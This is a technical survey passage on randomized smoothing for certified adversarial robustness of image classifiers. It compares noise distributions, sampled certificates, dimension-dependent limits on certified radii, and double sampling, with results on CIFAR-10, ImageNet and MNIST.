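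Input-dependent noise can have a valid certificate if the proof accounts for how the noise is chosen. Súkeník and colleagues let σ vary slowly enough to bound its change between nearby inputs, though they think their design needs improvement. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier to certify the choice of σ. Tuning a single noise distribution for the whole model also avoids the problem, since every input receives the same noise.

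### How the method's authors defend it

*UniCR* acknowledges that its approximate optimization may not always satisfy the strict definition of certified robustness. It considers the error negligible because the starting points exploit the symmetry of the noise, the results closely match proven radii, and no attack in its tests changed the smoothed classifier's prediction. Those tests used six kinds of attack to alter CIFAR-10 images by exactly the computed radius.

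The attack results provide little evidence about the bound. A real network is usually far more robust than the worst-case classifier, as Lee and colleagues found for handwritten digits, so every attack could easily fail even if the radius were 25% too large.

The paper also concedes that per-input tuning may give an inaccurate certificate if someone has already altered the image, but argues that ordinary smoothing has the same weakness because p_A also depends on the input. The comparison fails because a certificate computed at the altered image with fixed noise also covers the original if the original is close enough, whereas tuning the noise may give the two images different smoothed classifiers.

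### Making a sampled certificate sound

Schuchardt and Günnemann faced a similar numerical problem with point-cloud classifiers whose predictions do not change under rotation. The worst-case classifier compares averages over all rotations, and the required probabilities have no formula. Their procedure certifies one altered point cloud at a time, using three one-sided confidence bounds, each computed from a fresh sample.

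1. Run the base classifier on noisy copies of the original input and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A.
2. Draw new noise values at the original input, sort their ratios, and choose one low enough that, with high probability, it does not exceed the true threshold.
3. Draw new noise values at the altered input and compute a lower bound on the probability that the ratio is at or below that threshold.

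All three bounds allow for error by lowering the final probability, so the certificate is valid as long as they all hold. The second and third steps don't run the network. For rotations in the plane, they only need samples from a four-dimensional normal distribution, and 100,000 of these take about 0.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Sampling reduces the radius only modestly. For Gaussian noise with a lower bound of 0.9 on p_A, 100,000 samples in each of the last two steps, and a failure probability of 0.00033 per bound, the radius is typically about 1.25σ, compared with the exact 1.28σ. It is smaller because the threshold is roughly the 89,680th smallest ratio instead of the 90,000th, and the estimated probability after the shift must exceed 0.505 instead of 0.5.

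Schuchardt and Günnemann use failure probabilities of α, α/2 and α/3 for their three bounds, citing the Holm–Bonferroni method. That method is for testing several hypotheses in order of their significance, but here all three bounds must hold at once. The levels add up to 11α/6, so with α = 0.001 the total failure probability could be as high as 0.0018. A small correction, giving each bound α/3, brings it back to 0.001.

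To obtain radii for many images, we can adapt this approach to build a table like the one for spherical noise. For each radius, we fix a threshold κ before drawing the samples and let the rival classes occupy the region where the ratio is at least κ. We then need an upper bound below 1/2 on the region's probability after the shift, and a lower bound p on its probability before the shift. Any image with p_A of at least 1 − p is certified at that radius. Ties in the ratio cause no error because the region never splits a level set.

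If a table fails, it affects every image certified with it, so its failure probability should be much smaller than that of a single image. Lowering the failure probability of a bound from 0.00033 to one in a billion widens its margin only from about 3.4 standard deviations to 6.

When p_A is close to 1, the rival region is so small that ordinary sampling rarely hits it. At the ceiling for 100,000 unanimous votes, its probability before the shift is only 0.00007, so 100,000 noise values would hit it about seven times. A better method is to draw the noise at the shifted input, where about half the values hit the region, and weight each hit by one over its likelihood ratio. The average weight, counting misses as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original probability, and no weight exceeds 1/κ. For Gaussian noise at this ceiling, 1/κ is about 0.0007. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability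 of one in a billion, the estimate is then within about 10% of the true value, and allowing for this error reduces the radius by less than 1%.

Each of these bounds covers a single shift, so certifying a radius also requires proving which direction is worst. Such proofs exist for spherical noise, for ℓ1 shifts when the noise has independent log-concave coordinates, and for ℓ∞ shifts when the noise has independent, symmetric, single-peaked coordinates. When we have no such proof, we can use the differential method to bound all directions at once.

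For Laplace noise and a direction u of ℓ2 length 1, the gain of a noise value is Σ uᵢ sign(zᵢ)/λ. This has mean 0 and variance 1/λ² for every u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a region of probability p can therefore grow at a rate of at most √(p(1 − p))/λ, whatever the direction. Integrating the reciprocal of this rate from 1 − p_A to 1/2 gives a sound ℓ2 radius:

R = λ arcsin(2p_A − 1).

The same steps work for any independent noise coordinates with a common density, provided the density has no jumps and the gain has finite variance. We replace λ with one over the standard deviation of the gain in one coordinate. For Cauchy noise of scale 1, this factor is √2, so the sound radius at p_A = 0.9 is 1.31. For Laplace noise at the same p_A, the formula gives 0.93λ. The even shift gives an upper bound of about 1.29λ on the true ℓ2 radius for a CIFAR-10 image, so the true Laplace radius lies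 between 0.93λ and about 1.29λ.

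## What the noises have in common and where they differ

Every certificate so far comes from the same worst-case calculation, so we can compare the noises directly once they have the same strength. The usual measure of strength is the variance per coordinate, σ². (Cauchy noise has no finite variance, so this comparison leaves it out.)

### Radii at equal variance

With σ = 1, Laplace noise has scale λ = 0.71 and uniform noise extends to λ = 1.73. The earlier formulas then give these ℓ1 radii.

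| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 4.39 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when p_A is below about 0.933, and Laplace noise does when p_A is above about 0.954. Gaussian noise gives the largest radius only between these two values.

Each radius is the quantile F⁻¹(p_A) of the noise in one coordinate. This quantile grows faster with p_A where the density is lower. Just above p_A = 1/2, the uniform radius grows fastest because uniform noise has the lowest density at the centre, 0.29 compared with 0.40 for Gaussian and 0.71 for Laplace noise. Near p_A = 1, the radius depends mostly on the tails. Uniform noise has no tails, so its radius cannot exceed 1.73, while the long tail of Laplace noise gives it the largest radius. If 100,000 samples all agree, the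 radii are 1.73 for uniform, 3.81 for Gaussian and 6.28 for Laplace noise.

The order also changes with the norm. The next table is for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) with σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9. For Laplace noise and ℓ2 shifts, it gives the range that contains the true radius.

| Noise | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.023 |
| Laplace | 1.14 | 0.66–0.91 | 0.016 |
| Uniform on a cube | 1.39 | 0.032 | 0.0006 |
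| Uniform on a ball | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.019 |

With σ = 0.5, the Gaussian ℓ∞ radius is about three brightness steps per colour value, while the cube's is 0.07 of a step. When an adversary shifts every coordinate by r, each coordinate's shift removes another slice of the overlap between the original and shifted cubes. These losses add up over all d coordinates, so r can only be of order 1/d. For Gaussian noise, the d terms of the log-ratio have random signs and partly cancel, so r can be of order 1/√d.

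In high dimensions, the shape of the density's level sets matters more than how the density falls off. Uniform noise and noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) both have cubes as level sets, and at σ = 1 their certified ℓ1 radii are nearly equal, at 3.464(p_A − 1/2) and 3.462(p_A − 1/2). Yang and colleagues prove that, for p_A just above 1/2, the best level sets are Wulff crystals, which are cubes for ℓ1 shifts and spheres for ℓ2 shifts.

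They also tested Zhang and colleagues' idea of multiplying the density by a factor that puts more noise near zero. At equal variance and equal p_A, this factor only reduced the radius, so it can help only if the base classifier achieves a higher p_A under such noise.

These comparisons use the tight radius or a close bound. Certificates that compare noise distributions through f-divergences are generally looser when they use only p_A. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) ranks five divergences for Gaussian noise, and even the best, the Rényi divergence, gives a radius smaller than the tight one.

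### Certified accuracy in experiments

A radius formula alone cannot determine which noise is best in practice, because p_A also depends on how well a network classifies images under that noise. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each noise at each of several variances, on images with that noise added. They certified with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, then reported the highest accuracy across variances at each radius. The table shows certified accuracy in percent against ℓ1 shifts.

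| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 33 | 28 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 51 | 43 | 27 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 24 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

No single classifier achieves all the values in a row, because the best σ changes with the radius. The search covered σ from 0.15 to 1.5 for every noise, and up to 3.5 for noises with cubic level sets, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise requires the larger values to certify large radii, because its certified radius cannot exceed 2.6 at σ = 1.5. Laplace noise has no such cap, but a larger σ might also have improved its results at large radii, so the last two columns may overstate the advantage of uniform noise.

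After tuning, other noises with cubic level sets only matched uniform noise, and noises with other level sets did worse. Against ℓ2 shifts, exponential and power-law noises with spherical level sets likewise only matched Gaussian noise. Noises with spherical level sets also did better against ℓ∞ shifts than those with cubic level sets.

### Why networks do better with uniform noise

The formulas explain part of the gap in ℓ1 accuracy. With σ = 1, certifying a radius of 1 requires p_A = 0.79 for uniform noise, 0.84 for Gaussian and 0.88 for Laplace. But Yang and colleagues conclude that much more of the gap comes from how well networks learn under each noise.

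They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with simpler networks. A fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, was equally accurate on unaltered images under all three noises at the same σ. Uniform noise still gave it the highest certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin. AlexNet, an early convolutional network that processes small patches of neighbouring pixels, was much more accurate under uniform noise than under the other two. The difference was larger still for the modern convolutional network used in the main experiment.

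Another test applied a fixed rotation in the 3,072-dimensional input space, which mixes all the pixel values. Rotating only the noise eliminated the advantage of uniform noise, while rotating only the images reduced it. A likely reason is that each coordinate of the rotated noise is a weighted sum of many independent values, which is nearly Gaussian whatever the original noise was. The network then can no longer benefit from the limit of λ on how far uniform noise moves a pixel.

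At σ = 0.5, every network was most accurate under the noise it was trained with, so training with an easy noise and certifying with one that has a better formula did not work.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, reached a different conclusion about training. They used independent coordinates with density proportional to exp(−|t/λ|^k) and retrained a convolutional network for each k and σ. For the CIFAR-10 image with the median certified radius, p_A depended on σ but hardly on k. Neither paper settles the disagreement, but one possible explanation is that they tested finite values of k, where the noise lacks the sharp cutoff of uniform noise. Another is that they looked at the median image, while a gain in certified accuracy may come from other images.

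### A limit in high dimensions

For p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm of a shift is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). The norms used so far have p = 1 and p = 2, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit for large p. At fixed σ and p_A, the Gaussian ℓp radius falls in proportion to d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noises might give good guarantees for other norms, but in 2020 several groups found that, for p above 2, the radius shrinks with dimension for other noises too.

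The proof by Kumar and colleagues is the simplest. Let the noise coordinates be independent and symmetric, with variance σ² each. Consider a base classifier that returns the top class when the sum of the noise coordinates is below a threshold s, and a rival class otherwise. The sum has variance dσ², so by Chebyshev's inequality and symmetry it exceeds s with probability at most dσ²/(2s²). If this probability is 1 − p_A, then s is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − p_A))). Shifting every coordinate by r moves the sum by rd, and the rival draws level when rd = s. No certificate that uses only p_A can therefore give an ℓ∞ radius larger than

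σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.9, the bound is 0.040σ, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 0.023σ. So no independent symmetric noise with the same variance and the same p_A can improve on Gaussian noise by more than 75%. At p_A = 0.99, the bound allows at most a threefold improvement.

The obvious way around this is to let σ grow with d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, calculated how much noise that would take, without assuming independent coordinates. Suppose a noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius R for every base classifier whenever p_A exceeds p_B by more than g. Then its average variance per coordinate is at least

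R² d (1 − g)/(800 g²).

The ℓ∞ ball of radius R contains at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts of Euclidean length R√d. The noise needs a large variance along each of them to make the shifted and unshifted distributions hard to tell apart, and its total variance is at least the sum of the variances in these directions.

The theorem gives the right order of growth, but its constant is far from exact. For ImageNet with a radius of eight brightness steps and g = 0.5, it requires σ to be at least 0.61. Cohen and colleagues trained usable classifiers with σ = 1, so this requirement alone does not rule out such a certificate. Gaussian noise would need σ = 18, or 18 times the full range of a pixel value.

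Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for a noise they had designed for ℓ∞ shifts. If the noise's largest entry stays at a fixed scale as the dimension d grows, the certificate eventually gives no guarantee.

Yang and colleagues avoid assumptions about variance altogether. They even allow a different noise distribution at every input. Their theorem requires two properties:

1. If the top class has probability at least 1/2 + m, no shift shorter than R makes it lose its majority.
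2. For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some region has noise probabilities at the two inputs that differ by at least η.

Without the second property, extremely strong noise would give a large radius by making all inputs look alike. If m/η is small enough, the two properties imply

R ≤ K (m/η)^(1/4) · min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)),

where K is a universal constant. For fixed m and η, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii therefore cannot grow with d, and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this order for every p.

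The factor √d comes from shifting all d coordinates at once. The distance between two noise distributions is measured here by total variation, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any region. By the second property, shifting one coordinate by 1 moves the distribution by at least η. Shifting every coordinate by 1, with random signs, keeps the ℓ∞ length of the shift at 1, but the effects cannot cancel completely. If the distribution changed in proportion to the shift, the average combined change would be at least of order η√d, because total variation has cotype 2. Keeping the change below m would then require a shift of ℓ∞ length at most of order m/(η√d). The full proof handles distributions that do not change proportionally, and its bound depends more weakly on m/η.

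The second property is more demanding for ℓ∞ shifts than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it very mild. Two pictures at ℓ∞ distance 1 may differ in a single pixel, and few classifiers need to distinguish them. If σ grows in proportion to √d, Gaussian noise keeps a constant ℓ∞ radius for fixed p_A. This noise hides changes to single pixels, which violates the second property, but pictures that differ in a fixed share of their pixels remain distinguishable. The enlarged images that Cohen and colleagues constructed are an example, since their ℓ∞ radius stays the same as d grows.

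Kumar and colleagues tested this on real images by training classifiers on CIFAR-10 at three resolutions. With σ = 0.12, p_A rose enough with resolution to outweigh the loss from the larger d, so the certified radii grew even for p above 2. But they found no such compensation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose images are larger but also harder to classify. With σ = 0.25, the median ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet. Since ImageNet has 49 times as many coordinates, an equal ℓ2 radius gives an ℓ∞ radius only a seventh as large.

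For ℓ2 shifts, the radius shrinks as the dimension d grows only if we hold the total length of the noise fixed, which means reducing σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes more generally that the ℓ2 radius shrinks with d, because a bound by Wu and colleagues contains a factor of 5/√d. But the bound multiplies this factor by the p_A quantile of the noise vector's length. For Gaussian noise that quantile is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any high dimension.

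### Several constraints in place of one

The limit applies to certificates that use only p_A. Ettedgui and colleagues show how much such a certificate can underestimate robustness in high dimensions. In their example, the noise is uniform on a ball and the rival class occupies a very narrow cone that starts at the input. Almost no noise falls into the cone, before or after a shift, so the top class keeps nearly all its probability. But as d grows, the worst-case probability computed from p_A falls towards zero, because the ball and its shifted copy hardly overlap.

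They also looked for signs of this loss in real networks. When the certificate is exact for this noise, slightly enlarging the ball must lower the top-class probability. On CIFAR-10, enlarging it raised the probability for nearly half of the correctly classified images. But the count includes increases of any size, so sampling error may account for some of them.

The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Chernoff and Scheffé published in 1952, handles several known probabilities at once. Its worst-case classifier h* returns the top class where q(z − δ) is less than a weighted sum of the densities q₁, …, qₙ under which we know the top-class probability. For any other h, the product

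(h(z) − h*(z)) · (q(z − δ) − κ₁q₁(z) − … − κₙqₙ(z))

is never negative, for the same reason as before. If h and h* have the same probability under every qᵢ, integrating the product shows that h keeps at least as much probability after the shift as h* does.

The three-value noise from the earlier example illustrates the benefit. It takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and with p_A = 0.85 the top class could fall to 0.45 after a shift of 1. Suppose we also measure the top-class probability under a second noise that gives each of the three values probability 1/3, and the result is again 0.85. The two measurements together imply that the top class receives exactly 0.85 of the value 0. For the values −1 and 1, its shares must add up to 1.7, so it receives at least 0.7 of the value 1. After the shift it keeps at least

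0.25 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5625,

and we can certify the shift. The smoothed classifier is the same as before, and only our knowledge of it has changed. If both measurements are only lower bounds, the guarantee weakens to 0.525, which is still enough.

The gradient of the smoothed probability, which gives the direction and rate of its fastest increase, can serve as another constraint. For Gaussian noise the gradient is the average of h(z)z/σ², which is linear in h, so the lemma still applies. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues used this constraint in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* to enlarge the certified region. Without it, the worst case is a half-space, which has the largest gradient possible for its p_A. If the classifier's gradient is smaller than that, the worst case for the top class is instead a slab between two parallel planes.

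For example, if p_A = 0.9, σ = 1 and the gradient is zero, the slab extends 1.645 on either side of the input. Its probability falls to 1/2 after a shift of 1.64, so the certified ℓ2 radius rises from 1.28 to 1.64. Mohapatra and colleagues report significant gains for ℓ1 shifts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but smaller ones for ℓ2 shifts. They also prove that the derivatives of all orders at one input completely determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier. The dimension limit therefore cannot hold for certificates that use derivatives of every order, although estimating even the first derivative takes a lot of computation.

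### Double sampling

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* adds one measurement, the top-class probability under a second noise. In principle, this is enough to certify the smoothed classifier's true radius if there are two classes and the second noise covers exactly the region of one of them. Finding such a noise would require already knowing the region, so the method usually relies on a weaker property called concentration. A base classifier has this property if it returns the correct class for practically every noise vector shorter than a length T, set so that a fixed share of Gaussian noise vectors, such as half, is shorter than T.

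An example shows the value of this information without the lemma. Suppose the noise is Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the classifier returns the top class for the shortest 90% of noise vectors. These vectors fill a ball of radius 56.3σ. A high-dimensional noise vector is almost perpendicular to any given shift, so a shift of length r adds about r² to its squared length. After a shift of 10σ, half of the shifted vectors are still inside the ball. The certified radius is therefore about 10σ, compared with 1.28σ from p_A = 0.9 alone.

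For Gaussian noise, this radius grows only as d^(1/4), because nearly all noise vectors have the same length and a modest increase takes many of them outside the ball. To reach order √d, the method smooths with density proportional to ‖z‖₂^(−2k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2λ²)), where k is close to d/2, so that the lengths vary widely. The second noise has the same density but only includes vectors shorter than T. If the concentration property holds, k is within 15 of d/2 and d is large enough, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least

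0.02σ√d.

This is 7.8σ for an ImageNet picture. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ does not shrink with d.

Sampling removes most of this advantage. The theorem needs the second probability to be exactly 1, but 100,000 unanimous samples only show that it is at least 0.99993. In the Gaussian example, a rival class could occupy a half-space of probability 0.00007, which the samples could miss, and a shift of 3.8σ would raise that probability to 1/2. In the paper's simulations, sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth, but the certificate remains larger than the ordinary one and improves with more samples.

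In the main experiments, each of the two measurements used 50,000 samples and half the failure probability, so together they used the same 100,000 samples as the ordinary certificate. Both certificates applied to the same networks, smoothed with the density above. The second noise was the truncated noise on ImageNet and a weaker version of the first noise on the other datasets. The table shows certified accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images, before and after adding the second measurement. MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits. Consistency training encourages a network to make similar predictions for different noisy copies of an image.

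| Dataset and training | ℓ2 radius 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy images | 88.4 → 89.8 | 25.5 → 34.1 | 0.9 → 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 18.9 → 20.6 | 4.1 → 6.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 33.2 → 35.3 | 13.7 → 18.7 | 3.6 → 5.7 |
| ImageNet, consistency training | 36.8 → 39.3 | 19.1 → 22.6 | 8.5 → 10.4 |

The gains are consistent but far smaller than the theory might suggest. In another ImageNet test, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius of a network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. Training with the noise used for smoothing improved both certificates, but it improved the ordinary certificate more, which narrowed the gap between them.

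The paper also acknowledges that double sampling did not set a record. Ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and a certificate from p_A alone gave similar or slightly higher accuracy. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) nevertheless described double sampling as the only proposed solution to the dimension problem that came with proofs.
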